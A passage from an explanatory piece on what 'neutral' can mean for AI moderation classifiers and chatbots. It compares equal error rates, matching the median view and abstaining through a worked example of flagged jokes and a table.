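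Fisher and colleagues still think trying to be more neutral is worthwhile. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Several suit a chatbot better than a classifier. For example, a chatbot can present all the reasonable views on a question, but a moderation system has to remove a joke or leave it up. The operator of a classifier can decline to decide, disclose its position, treat the same post the same way whoever sends it, or let users choose between systems with different leanings. Another of the eight, matching each user's own views, could work for a filter on one person's feed, but not for removing a post from the whole site.

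### Three meanings that conflict

For a yes-or-no decision, "neutral" could mean having equal error rates, matching the median view, or abstaining. In the earlier example, 70% of group A and 35% of group B would flag the 50 jokes about a religion. Here we assume the two groups are the same size.

Equal error rates usually mean that a classifier is wrong equally often about different groups of people. Without an agreed ground truth, the nearest equivalent is to be wrong equally often by each side's standard. A's majority wants all 50 jokes removed and B's majority wants none removed, so equalizing the errors means removing 25. A system that follows the median view removes all 50, because the median view on a yes-or-no question is the majority's, and 52.5% of all users would flag the jokes. A system that abstains sends all 50 to reviewers and leaves them up until the reviewers decide.

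| Meaning of "neutral" | Jokes removed | Wrong by A's majority | Wrong by B's majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal error rates | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Matching the median view | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Abstaining, before review | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Each rule is defensible, but the system can follow only one. Removing 25 of 50 similar jokes balances the groups but treats the people who posted them arbitrarily. The median view depends on who counts as a user. If group B made up 60% of users, only 49% of all users would flag the jokes, and all 50 would stay. Abstaining leaves a joke up until a reviewer reaches it, as most of B wants, though the service could hide jokes awaiting review, as most of A wants.

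If a contract requires only a "neutral" moderation system, the vendor makes this choice. The buyer should specify the rule, whose views count, and what happens to a post while it waits for review.
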